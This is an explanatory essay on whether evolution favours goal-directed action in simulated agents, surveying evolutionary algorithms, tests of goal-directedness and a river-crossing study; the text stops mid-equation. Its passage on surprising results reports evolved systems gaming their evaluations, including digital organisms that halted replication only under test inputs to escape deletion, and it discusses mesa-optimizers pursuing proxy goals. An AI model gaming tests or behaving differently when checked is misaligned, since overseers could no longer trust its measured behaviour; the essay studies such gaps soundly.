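# Does evolution select for goal-directed action in artificial agents? What simulations test and show

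## The question and the background it needs

An action is goal-directed when an agent chooses it because of the outcome it expects, so that the action changes if the agent stops wanting the outcome or the outcome stops following. People act this way much of the time. Evolution does not require it, because a lineage lasts as long as its members leave enough descendants, and plants do that without pursuing goals. It is an open question whether agents that pursue goals still leave more descendants than agents that act by reflex, by imitation or at random. One way to study this is to simulate a population of simple agents on a computer, let the more successful ones reproduce with small variations, and see which kind becomes common.

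Three creatures live in a field with patches of food. The seeker pursues food as a goal. It predicts where each possible move would take it and picks the one that brings it closest to food. The copier moves the way the creatures around it are moving. The wanderer picks a direction at random. All three eat any food they step on, and the more a creature eats, the more offspring it has. Which of them leaves the most descendants?

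The seeker would probably do best in many fields, but prediction takes machinery and time, and a wrong prediction sends it straight to an empty patch. The copier needs almost none of that machinery or time, and it benefits when the agent it follows finds food. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, a study of simulated agents that have to cross a river, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis cite research on humans and animals in which learning from others does better than learning alone when the environment changes slowly, or when an individual's own cues are of little use. Even the wanderer eats about as well as the others where food is plentiful and evenly spread. Which agent does best therefore depends on the field and on who else is in it, and a simulation can show this for only one field at a time.

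### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The programs behind such simulations are evolutionary algorithms. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea of Darwinian problem-solving to the 1950s and describe several methods, from the 1960s onward, that differ in detail and share one loop. For the creatures in the field it goes like this:

1. The program creates a population of, say, a hundred creatures. Each has a genome, here a list of numbers that fixes how the creature behaves, and at the start the numbers are random.
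2. It evaluates every creature by putting it in the field for a fixed time and counting what it eats. The rule that turns a creature's performance into a score is the fitness function, and the score is the creature's fitness.
3. It selects parents, with a bias towards high scorers. The most widely used method is the tournament: draw a few creatures at random and keep the best of them. A weak creature can still become a parent if it happens to meet weaker ones.
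4. Crossover combines two parents' genomes into a new one, for example by taking some numbers from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. Mutation changes the new genome slightly, typically by adding a small random amount to some of the numbers. If the changes are too large, offspring no longer resemble their parents and the procedure turns into a random walk.
6. The offspring replace existing creatures. Some programs swap the whole population at once (generational replacement). Others put in one newcomer at a time and remove one creature to make room (steady-state replacement).

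Steps 2 to 6 then repeat, often for many thousands of rounds.

This loop involves no foresight. Selection improves the population but makes its members more alike, while crossover and mutation make them more varied. If the creatures become nearly identical too early, the search stalls around a mediocre design, a failure that Eiben and Schoenauer call premature convergence. One common remedy is to keep adding individuals with random genomes, known as random immigrants.

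Chance affects almost every step, so one run proves very little. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and describe a typical analysis as more than 15 runs that differ only in the starting population. Anyone who claims that seekers out-reproduce copiers should report at least that many runs.

Some simulations have no fitness function. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals, and contrast it with programs in which digital organisms compete for storage space or processor time and copy themselves when they can. Fitness in those programs means reproductive success, which the researcher measures by counting descendants.

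### What offspring inherit, and what a creature learns

In most simulations of behaviour, the numbers in the genome are the weights of a neural network. The network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies every incoming number by the weight of the connection it came through and adds up the results.

Suppose a creature has a smell sensor on either side of its head, with readings L and R, and a single output that steers it, to the right when positive and to the left when negative:

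turn = (w₁ × L) + (w₂ × R)

Let w₁ be −1 and w₂ be +1. If the smell of food is 0.2 on the left and 0.7 on the right, the output is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and the creature turns right, towards the food. A creature with the weights swapped gets −0.5 and turns away. It eats little and leaves few offspring. The creature that turns towards food leaves more, and they inherit its weights with small changes. After enough generations, nearly every creature turns towards the smell. Larger networks have layers of units between the sensors and the output, but inheritance works the same way.

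None of the creatures in this story learns anything. In *Learning and evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano use the word "learning" only for changes to the weights during an individual's lifetime that make the individual better adapted. Evolution changes the weights that individuals are born with. Floreano and Mattiussi point out, in slides for their textbook on bio-inspired AI, that learning can keep up with an environment that changes faster than the generations turn over. But a learner performs poorly until it has learned, may learn something false, and spends energy on learning.

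What a creature learns normally dies with it, but a researcher can program a simulation so that offspring also inherit the learned weights. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Lamarck. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) reports simulations of robots with and without it. Newborn robots had higher fitness with it, because the brains they inherited fitted their bodies better. Readers therefore have to check which process "learning" refers to in a given paper. Barnes and colleagues, for instance, often write that their agents "learn", although the agents' weights change only between generations.

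### Three things that "goal" can mean

In a simulation, "goal" can mean the fitness function, which the experimenter writes and which need not appear inside the creature. It can also mean a represented goal, something inside the creature that it uses to choose between actions. Or it can mean an apparent goal, the purpose an observer reads into the behaviour.

The creature with two smell sensors has a fitness function, food eaten, and an apparent goal, reaching food, but it has no represented goal. Its two weights and a sum contain no record of food as the thing to get and no comparison between possible moves. The seeker does have a represented goal, yet the two may score exactly the same in a field where all food smells.

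In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a machine learning system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. They call the training criterion the base objective, the criterion inside an optimizer the mesa-objective, and the objective that an ideal observer could infer from behaviour alone the behavioural objective. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to do whatever it does.

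This definition is strict because it depends on internal structure, regardless of how purposeful the behaviour looks. Hubinger and colleagues concede that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. But experimenters repeatedly observe the gap between score and goal, whether or not one accepts their definition.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. High-scoring networks evolved anyway, but they had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could get a perfect score by switching its response after each item. This strategy stopped working once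 the researchers randomized the order. Until then, an observer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the networks could tell food from poison.

In a cruder case, the computer scientist Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead they evolved to be tall and stiff, and to fall over.

An agent's apparent goal can mislead as badly as its score. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms under high mutation rates and wanted to keep their replication from speeding up, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs but copied themselves quickly outside it. Variants that happened to halt on those inputs escaped deletion, which is enough to explain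 why they spread. Although the behavior looks like hiding, this explanation doesn't require an organism to represent the test or want to pass it.

These stories don't show how often a high score comes from a reflex or a loophole, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. They do think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

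Even an agent that represents a goal may have a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so only a maze with blue doors and stray red objects would show which goal the agent has. They also compare the agent to human beings, though only as an evocative analogy. People pursue goals, but few care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. The seeker in the field likewise pursues food, which is a proxy goal, meaning one that goes along with fitness but is not fitness itself.

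### Weber's four types of action

The river-crossing study takes its vocabulary from sociology, where the seeker and the copier have counterparts. The German sociologist Max Weber counted human behaviour as action only when the person attaches a subjective meaning to it, and as social action when that meaning takes account of how others behave. He then listed four ways action can be oriented. The social theorist Jon Elster reproduces the list in his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000).

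- Goal-rational action (also "instrumentally rational") rests on expectations about how things and people will behave, which the actor uses as means to ends. Someone who plans the steps towards a long-term aim acts in this way.
- Value-rational action follows from a belief that the act is worth doing for its own sake, whatever its chances of success. A soldier who sacrifices himself for a comrade is an example.
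- Affective action comes from the actor's feelings at the time, as when a person hits someone in a rage.
- Traditional action comes from ingrained habit, such as eating with the utensils one has always used.

These are pure types. Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, stresses that real conduct nearly always mixes them and that Weber did not claim the list was exhaustive. In Elster's example of a mixture, a man who tracks down the person who insulted his sister may be angry, regard revenge as a duty, and go about it with great tactical skill.

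Weber's types of action fit the simulated creatures only loosely. His goal-rational actor weighs several ends against one another and considers side effects, whereas the seeker pursues one end without weighing it against anything else. The copier fits even less well, because Weber's traditional action is habit, and a creature that follows others to a new patch of food is not acting on habit. Barnes and colleagues connect habit to imitation by treating a cultural custom as acting as others do. That reading is reasonable, but it is their own, so a result about copying in a simulation bears only indirectly on tradition in Weber's sense.

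Weber's list does not include random movement, because a creature that moves at random attaches no meaning to its movement and so, by his definition, does not act. Barnes and colleagues added random action as a control, using random immigrants. They wanted to check whether any benefit of traditional action to a population might come only from the extra variety, which random immigrants also provide.

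### Fitness and competition

Suppose each seeker in a field of seekers finds 10 units of food and uses 2 of them on prediction, which leaves 8. In a field of copiers, nobody looks for food, and each creature stumbles on 3. Seekers are therefore fitter when each kind has a field to itself. But a single copier placed among seekers can follow them, pick up 9 units and use none on prediction. It has more offspring than its neighbours, so copiers spread. As they multiply, there are fewer seekers to follow, and the copiers' advantage shrinks. The two kinds may end up sharing the field. Biologists call this pattern, in which a trait gives an advantage only while it is rare, negative frequency-dependent selection.

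The numbers are invented, but they show why a higher score in isolation isn't enough to predict what happens under selection. We therefore need to ask both whether pursuing a goal raises an agent's fitness and whether goal pursuit spreads through a population when it competes with ways of acting that use fewer resources.

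## What counts as goal-directed action

To find out whether goal pursuit spreads through a population, a researcher has to know which agents pursue goals. A high score isn't enough to show that an agent does, as the networks in Ellefsen's food-and-poison experiment demonstrated. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of goal-directedness, each with its own test, and they disagree even about whether the creature with two smell sensors that turns towards food is goal-directed.

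### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to act on them. Dennett thinks we may attribute goals to anything if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

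*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays Go. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while supposing that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can pick strong moves without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. But "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights.

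Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A "device" in their sense is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that picks actions to serve a goal. Each explanation gives the observed actions some probability. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

One test compared two explanations, agent and device, for the moves of a triangle on a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25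 steps, its moves were more than 200 million times as probable under the device explanation. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

Whether a creature counts as an agent depends on which devices the researcher considers. No device in the balloon world can smell, so a creature that smelled its way to a balloon would probably count as an agent. If the researcher adds the rule "turn towards the stronger smell" to the list of devices, the same creature could count as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

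MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with pure chance instead of with a list of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that the agent pursues a given goal. For one decision between n options it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

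The average is over the actions the agent actually takes. P_β(action) is the probability that an imagined agent pursuing the goal with competence β would take that action. At β = 0 the imagined agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. At each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, to assume as little as possible about the agent.

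Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. Cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let getting the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The imagined agent goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse.
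3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. A coin toss would give log 0.5 = −0.69.
5. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG score of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

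A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. No value of β predicts its moves better than a coin toss, so its MEG for cheese is 0. If the researcher instead supposes that its goal is to be on the left, its MEG is the maximum, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic behaviour scores the maximum if the researcher may treat the agent's own actions as its goal. They also warn that a low score may mean only that the researcher measured the wrong variable.

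They also tested optimal behaviour in a grid with a cliff, and found that MEG for the goal fell as they enlarged the goal region. When more ways of behaving succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. By the same reasoning, a perfect fitness score on an easy task is weak evidence that an evolved agent has a goal.

Other researchers look at how an agent recovers from disturbance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of artificial life, summarises Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same end state after a disturbance. This covers several traditional signs of purpose, such as persistence and reaching one end from many starting points. Heylighen also requires the system to be far from equilibrium, which rules out a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl and would otherwise seem to qualify.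 The same requirement excludes virtual creatures that show many of these signs of purpose in a world without any energy variable.

The creature with two smell sensors does well by most of these standards. In a field where all food smells, it goes to food as reliably as the seeker, so its MEG can be just as high, and it turns back towards food after a push. If that is enough for goal-directed action, the claim that selection favours goal-directed action is almost trivial, since selection favours creatures that reliably reach food. The more interesting claim is that selection favours agents that act because they expect an outcome over agents whose reflexes happen to produce the same outcome. Testing that claim requires a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

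### Changing the outcome

One way to tell goal-directed action from other behavior is to change what an action leads to and see whether the system adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently.

Suppose a researcher reverses the steering of the creature with two sensors, so that the output that used to turn it right now turns it left. The creature turns away from food until it starves. If the researcher instead reverses the steering of a whole population and lets it evolve, the weights will probably change sign within some generations, even though no individual creature adapts. The question is whether selection favours individuals that pursue goals, so only adaptation by an individual within its own lifetime counts.

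In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend criteria they first set out in 1990 for explaining an animal's action in terms of goals. Such an explanation is justified only if experiments show that the action results from a belief that it brings about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. Well-adapted behaviour is not enough, because evolution can make a reflex look rational in the circumstances in which it evolved. Researchers therefore have to watch the animal in settings where its actions have consequences they would not have in nature.

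Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal predicts food, and pecks at the signal. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The signal stops predicting food, and the pecking dies out. Once the pigeon stops pecking, food follows the signal again, so the pecking resumes. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Their critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position may get food often enough to go on believing that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the pattern, because the pecking returns after the trials in which *not* pecking brought food. A bird that wanted food and knew what pecking did would respond to those trials by holding back.

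The best-known test of this kind changes the value of the outcome. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the original experiment by Adams and Dickinson, published in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters gave the rats injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. In one group the illness came with eating the pellets, and these rats came to eat fewer of them. In the other group the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
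3. All the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now delivered nothing. The rats that had fallen ill from the pellets pressed less than the others.

Because the lever delivered nothing in the last step, the rats had no chance to learn that pressing now had a bad result. If pressing had still produced pellets, each press would have led to something nauseating, which could have weakened even a habit. To press less, the rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. *Investigating habits* contrasts this with a stimulus-response reflex, which contains no record of the outcome and so should continue unchanged. The drop in pressing appears in rats that have not kept practising long after learning the task.

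Illness might also make a rat less active in general. To rule this out, researchers can teach a rat two actions that earn different rewards, then devalue only one reward. Rescorla did this with a lever and a chain, where one earned food pellets and the other a sucrose solution. After he paired one reward with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it.

Another test keeps the outcome's value the same but breaks the link between action and outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the same food starts arriving whether it presses or not. The rat usually then presses less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. *Hierarchical Action Control* combines the tests by defining an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to its causal link with its consequences and to the value of those consequences.

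A positive result on these tests is stronger evidence than a negative one. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose and then made them ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again afterwards pressed less. The others had apparently not yet found out that they disliked it. In the 2005 study, rats had to perform one action and then another to get sucrose. After a single illness, they performed the later action less, but they performed the earlier one less only if they had tasted the sucrose again. A researcher who measured only the earlier action in rats that had not tasted the sucrose again would have wrongly concluded that these rats did not care about the outcome.

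Simulated agents can also fail the devaluation test for lack of information. The genome fixes the weights of many evolved networks for life, and such an agent may have no way to register that a food has become bad. If it can't register the change, it will fail the test whether or not it is goal-directed. A fair test needs an agent with memory, learning or some input that carries the new value.

An input of this kind can also produce a false positive. Suppose the creature with two sensors has a hunger signal that multiplies its output:

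turn = hunger × (R − L)

When the creature is full, its hunger is 0 and it stops turning towards food, so it passes a simple devaluation test even though it has no expectation about what turning will bring. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a different kind of computational model, in which the sight of the lever activates a representation of the food. This activation biases the choice of action, and its strength depends on how hungry the animal is. Because the value is attached to the food rather than to any one action, a single change in value could affect every action the agent has linked to that food.

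This suggests a stricter test for evolved agents. The researcher teaches the agent a new way to get a familiar food, devalues the food, and checks whether the agent immediately performs the new action less often. The agent's ancestors should also never have encountered the change, because if hunger, poisoning or broken levers were common in its evolutionary past, selection could have built a separate reflex for each.

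### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can also read every weight in a simulated agent, and some definitions, such as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, depend on the agent's internals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. The paper contrasts combining goals with combining behaviours. Suppose a rat sometimes wants the big yellow cheese and the small blue one, and at other times the big yellow one and the small pink one. If it combines these goals, it wants all three cheeses and can plan a route to them. Combining only the behaviours it would produce for each goal will generally give a different result. An evolved agent that finds a good route the first time it faces such a combination is therefore more likely to represent goals than one that mixes two old routes.

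Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks what a simulated organism would need inside it to have a goal of its own. Her organisms, called animats, live in a world 16 units by 36 in which blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat can move one unit sideways at each step. In the simple version of the task, it should catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness is the number of blocks it handles correctly. Its brain is a small network of logic gates with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. The network starts with no connections, and mutation and selection add them.

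Albantakis reports on 50 populations that evolved independently for 60,000 generations. Thirteen reached perfect fitness, with different wiring and different ways of moving. Six of the 13 had feedback connections.

Albantakis compares two of the perfect brains. In one, signals run only forwards, from sensors through hidden elements to motors. In the other, two hidden elements also feed back into each other. An observer could describe either animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. But she argues that a goal can mean something to a system itself only if the system forms a unit regardless of how an observer groups its parts. She looks for such units with integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. Its measure Φ is, roughly, the information lost when one cuts a system into parts at its weakest point. Φ is above zero for the two linked elements and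 zero for the forward-only brain, which Albantakis calls a cascade of switches. She concludes that we cannot infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed.

The experiment shows that equally fit agents can differ in causal structure, but not that they can differ in whether they have goals. Showing that would take a pair in which only one agent has a goal, and Albantakis does not say that either animat has one. She thinks goals require an enormous number of mechanisms, and that her animats are a long way from having them.

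A nonzero Φ is also neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directed action. Albantakis accepts that a forward-only network could in principle solve any task if it were large enough and had enough time. Such a network could then pass the devaluation test with a Φ of zero. And two elements that feed back into each other can have a nonzero Φ without storing anything about an outcome. Φ may still matter for whether there is anything it is like to have a goal.

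Fitness can be good evidence about goals when researchers measure it in environments chosen to distinguish between the possible explanations. The seeker and the creature with two sensors scored equally in a single environment, so those scores alone cannot reveal their goals. But if a familiar-smelling food becomes poisonous, the seeker may start to avoid it while the other creature keeps eating it, and their scores will then differ.

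Albantakis also considers whether a brain contains information about its environment beyond its current sensor readings. By this standard, a camera represents nothing, however many pixels it has. In a similar block-catching task, even larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits of this information, so their behaviour seems to need very little knowledge of the world. Information that a researcher can extract from a brain may have no effect on its behaviour. In a simulation, the researcher can easily check this by overwriting the hidden state and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

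### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or its internals. They think a measurement describes how well a formal model fits the system, and that another observer could reasonably use a different model.

Part of their case is that behaviour may not reveal what an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Each goal would lead to different behaviour in a situation the researcher hasn't tried, and the list of possible goals is endless. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wanted to end up there.

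Other agents make the problem worse. MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which can see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. The calculation needs assumptions about how each mouse reasons about the other, and it quickly grows too large to carry out. This affects any simulation in which agents share a world, including part of the river-crossing study.

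Looking inside an agent doesn't solve the problem either, in their view, because many different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into classes involves no choice between outcomes, and it is hard to tell what a network does from its weights alone. A researcher who can also run the network and interfere with it has much more evidence.

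Their more general point is sound. Every test described so far depends on assumptions about which reflexes to consider, which variable might be the goal, or whether the rat knows that the pellets are now bad. But this does not make the results arbitrary. People who disagree about whether a mouse wants cheese or just food can test this by offering it bread. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the reply that measures of goal-directedness are imperfect in theory but useful in practice. They are open to it, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. MacDermott and colleagues already take a similar view of their own measure, describing it as evidence for goal-directedness relative to a set of variables.

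Simulations suit measures of goal-directedness about as well as any setting could, because the experimenter wrote the environment, can run any behaviour in it, and can repeat a test on exact copies of the same agent. The remaining difficulties are choosing the right candidate goals and handling agents that respond to one another.

More recent work combines these methods to make up for the weaknesses of each. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves in a grid world with the best possible moves, and also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. A researcher can then check whether a bad move made sense given that map. If it did, the move is evidence of a wrong belief, and the agent may still have had the goal.

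### A working definition

The most useful definition for comparing evolved agents is the one used in experiments on rats. Under this definition, an action is goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the agent expects, and changes when the agent stops wanting that outcome or the action stops producing it. The change has to happen within the agent's lifetime, and it should not be a reflex that evolved for that specific situation.

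The creature with two smell sensors does not meet this definition, with or without its hunger signal. The seeker does if it can revise both what it wants and what it expects its moves to do. A component that selects sub-goals, like the one in the river-crossing agents, is not enough by itself, because its selections could also be fixed responses to what the agent senses. The definition does not mention consciousness, which an agent may or may not need to meet it.

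No single test covers the whole definition, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Test | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Behaviour that a goal predicts better than the reflexes considered | The researcher left the right reflex off the list |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Behaviour that a goal predicts better than chance | A reflex that reaches the goal scores as high as a plan |
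| Devaluing the outcome | Action that depends on what the outcome is now worth | The agent never registered the new value, or has a reflex for it |
| Breaking the link between action and outcome | Action that depends on what it brings about | The agent had too little time to notice the change |
| Combining familiar goals in a new way | Goals that the agent can use in planning | The new combination happens to suit an old routine |
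| Decoding internal states | Information about the goal inside the agent | The agent may not use that information |
| Φ (Albantakis) | Parts that act on one another as a unit | The unit may have no goal, and a planner may have a Φ of zero |

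## How the river-crossing study built three kinds of action into evolution

In the river-crossing study, an agent has to collect two objects, one on either side of a river that kills any agent that steps into it. To reach the second object, it must first build a bridge out of stones, and it gets no reward for building. An agent can finish the task alone, but a second agent in the same world can make the task easier or spoil it. This let Barnes and colleagues compare agents that evolve alone with agents that evolve in pairs.

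The task predates the study. *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours* (Robinson, Ellis and Channon, 2007) introduced the River Crossing Task, in which a simulated animal had to cross a river on a 20 by 20 grid without stepping on a trap. The animal scored only if it reached a resource on the far bank. When the researchers started with a river two cells wide, every animal scored zero, so selection could not favour one over another. They then tested every animal on three maps: the first already had a bridge, the second had a river one cell wide, and the third had the two-cell river. Animals then evolved to cross the wider river, but slowly and unevenly. It took about 99,000 tournaments on average until 80% of the animals tested could cross it, and the 15 runs ranged from 13,000 to 437,750. Little changed for long periods, until a bridge-builder appeared by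 chance and its behaviour spread.

Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis presented their own version, the River Crossing Dilemma, in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* (2019), and used it again a year later in *Beyond Goal-Rationality*. Barnes's doctoral thesis, *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems* (2021), describes the same experiments in more detail.

### The river and the payoff

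The grid has 19 by 19 cells, with a river of Water down the middle, four Stones on each bank, and Grass in every cell not otherwise occupied. Each agent has two Resources of its own to collect, one on each bank. The river is two cells deep, so a bridge takes two Stones in the same cell.

The Resource on the agent's own bank serves the same purpose as Robinson's easy first map. It lets agents earn something, and evolve an attraction to Resources, before any of them can build a bridge. Barnes thinks agents would have no incentive to risk going near the river if the only Resource were on the far bank.

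An agent's fitness is its payoff:

p = r/N − C × s(1 + s)/2 − f

- r is the number of Resources the agent has collected.
- N is the number it has to collect, which is 2.
- s is the number of Stones it has put in the river.
- C sets the price of Stones and is 0.1.
- f is 1 if the agent falls into the river and 0 if it doesn't.

The middle term makes each Stone dearer than the one before. The first costs 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.3, so two Stones cost 0.3 in total and three cost 0.6. Four outcomes matter most:

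- The agent collects only the near Resource: 1/2 − 0 = 0.5.
- It builds the whole bridge and collects both Resources: 2/2 − 0.1 × (2 × 3)/2 = 0.7.
- It places one Stone, its partner places the other, and it collects both: 2/2 − 0.1 × (1 × 2)/2 = 0.9.
- Its partner builds the whole bridge and the agent just walks across: 2/2 − 0 = 1.0.

Barnes and colleagues count the goal as achieved when fitness reaches 0.7, so collecting both Resources is not always enough. An agent that uses three Stones and then collects both Resources scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which counts as a failure and is lower than the score of an agent that never leaves its own bank.

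The formula also lowers an agent's score for partly finished work. An agent that has collected the near Resource has a score of 0.5. If it then puts one Stone in the river and stops, its score falls to 0.4. If it finishes the bridge but doesn't cross, it has 0.2. Its score rises to 0.7 only if it crosses and collects the second Resource. If it drowns, it ends up with −0.5 or less. An agent that has evolved only part of the river-crossing behaviour therefore scores lower than one that stays on the near side, and nearly the whole sequence has to evolve before any of it raises the score.

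Stones carry a penalty because of the experiments with two agents. Without it, Barnes argues, a partner's actions would have little or no effect on an agent's score. With the penalty, the task resembles the Snowdrift Game, also called Chicken or Hawk-Dove. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and both can get home if either clears the road. Each would prefer that the other do it, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car.

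Barnes gives the payoffs for an agent that has collected its near Resource and will cross if there is a bridge:

| Stones the agent places | Partner places 0 | Partner places 1 | Partner places 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

(The corresponding table in *Beyond Goal-Rationality* leaves out the near Resource, so it has 0 and −0.1 in place of 0.5 and 0.4.)

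If the partner does nothing, the agent does best to build the bridge itself, for 0.7. If the partner builds the bridge, the agent does best to place no Stones, for 1.0. Both responses match the Snowdrift Game. But in that game a driver always gains by stopping while the other keeps digging, whereas here it depends on how many Stones the partner places. If the partner places exactly one, the agent does best to place one too, because otherwise there is no bridge and the agent is left with 0.5. Two agents that share the work therefore gain nothing by stopping, as long as each can count on the other for one Stone.

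The agents cannot perceive each other, so they cannot think about any of this or intend to cooperate with or exploit one another. Even so, cooperation and exploitation may emerge, as Barnes and colleagues put it.

### How an agent chooses its moves

Each agent has two neural networks. The deliberative network sets what Barnes and colleagues call sub-goals, and the reactive network turns these into steps on the grid.

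The deliberative network has six inputs, each 1 or 0. Four inputs register whether the agent is standing on Grass, a Resource, Water or a Stone. The fifth registers whether it is carrying a Stone, and the sixth whether the river contains a half-built bridge. The inputs feed four hidden neurons, which feed three outputs, one each for Resources, Stones and Water. An output of 1 means the agent is attracted to that kind of object, 0 means it is neutral, and −1 means it avoids that kind of object.

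To get these three values, the network passes a weighted sum through a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then applies two thresholds. A result above 0.65 becomes 1, a result below 0.35 becomes −1, and anything in between becomes 0. Robinson and colleagues had set their thresholds at 0.3 and −0.3. Barnes tried those first and found that agents wandered about when many objects attracted them in different directions at once. A side effect of her thresholds is that a signal of zero now leads to avoidance instead of neutrality.

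The network has no memory, and the weights on its 6 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 36 connections evolve. If an agent stands on one kind of cell at a time, its inputs can take at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and its three outputs can take 27. So the genome amounts to a small table that lists what attracts and repels the agent in each of at most 16 situations.

The reactive network has one neuron for each cell of the grid, and each neuron connects to its eight neighbours. It uses an equation that Yang and Meng developed for steering robots around obstacles:

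dxᵢ/dt = −A·xᵢ + Iᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·[xⱼ]⁺

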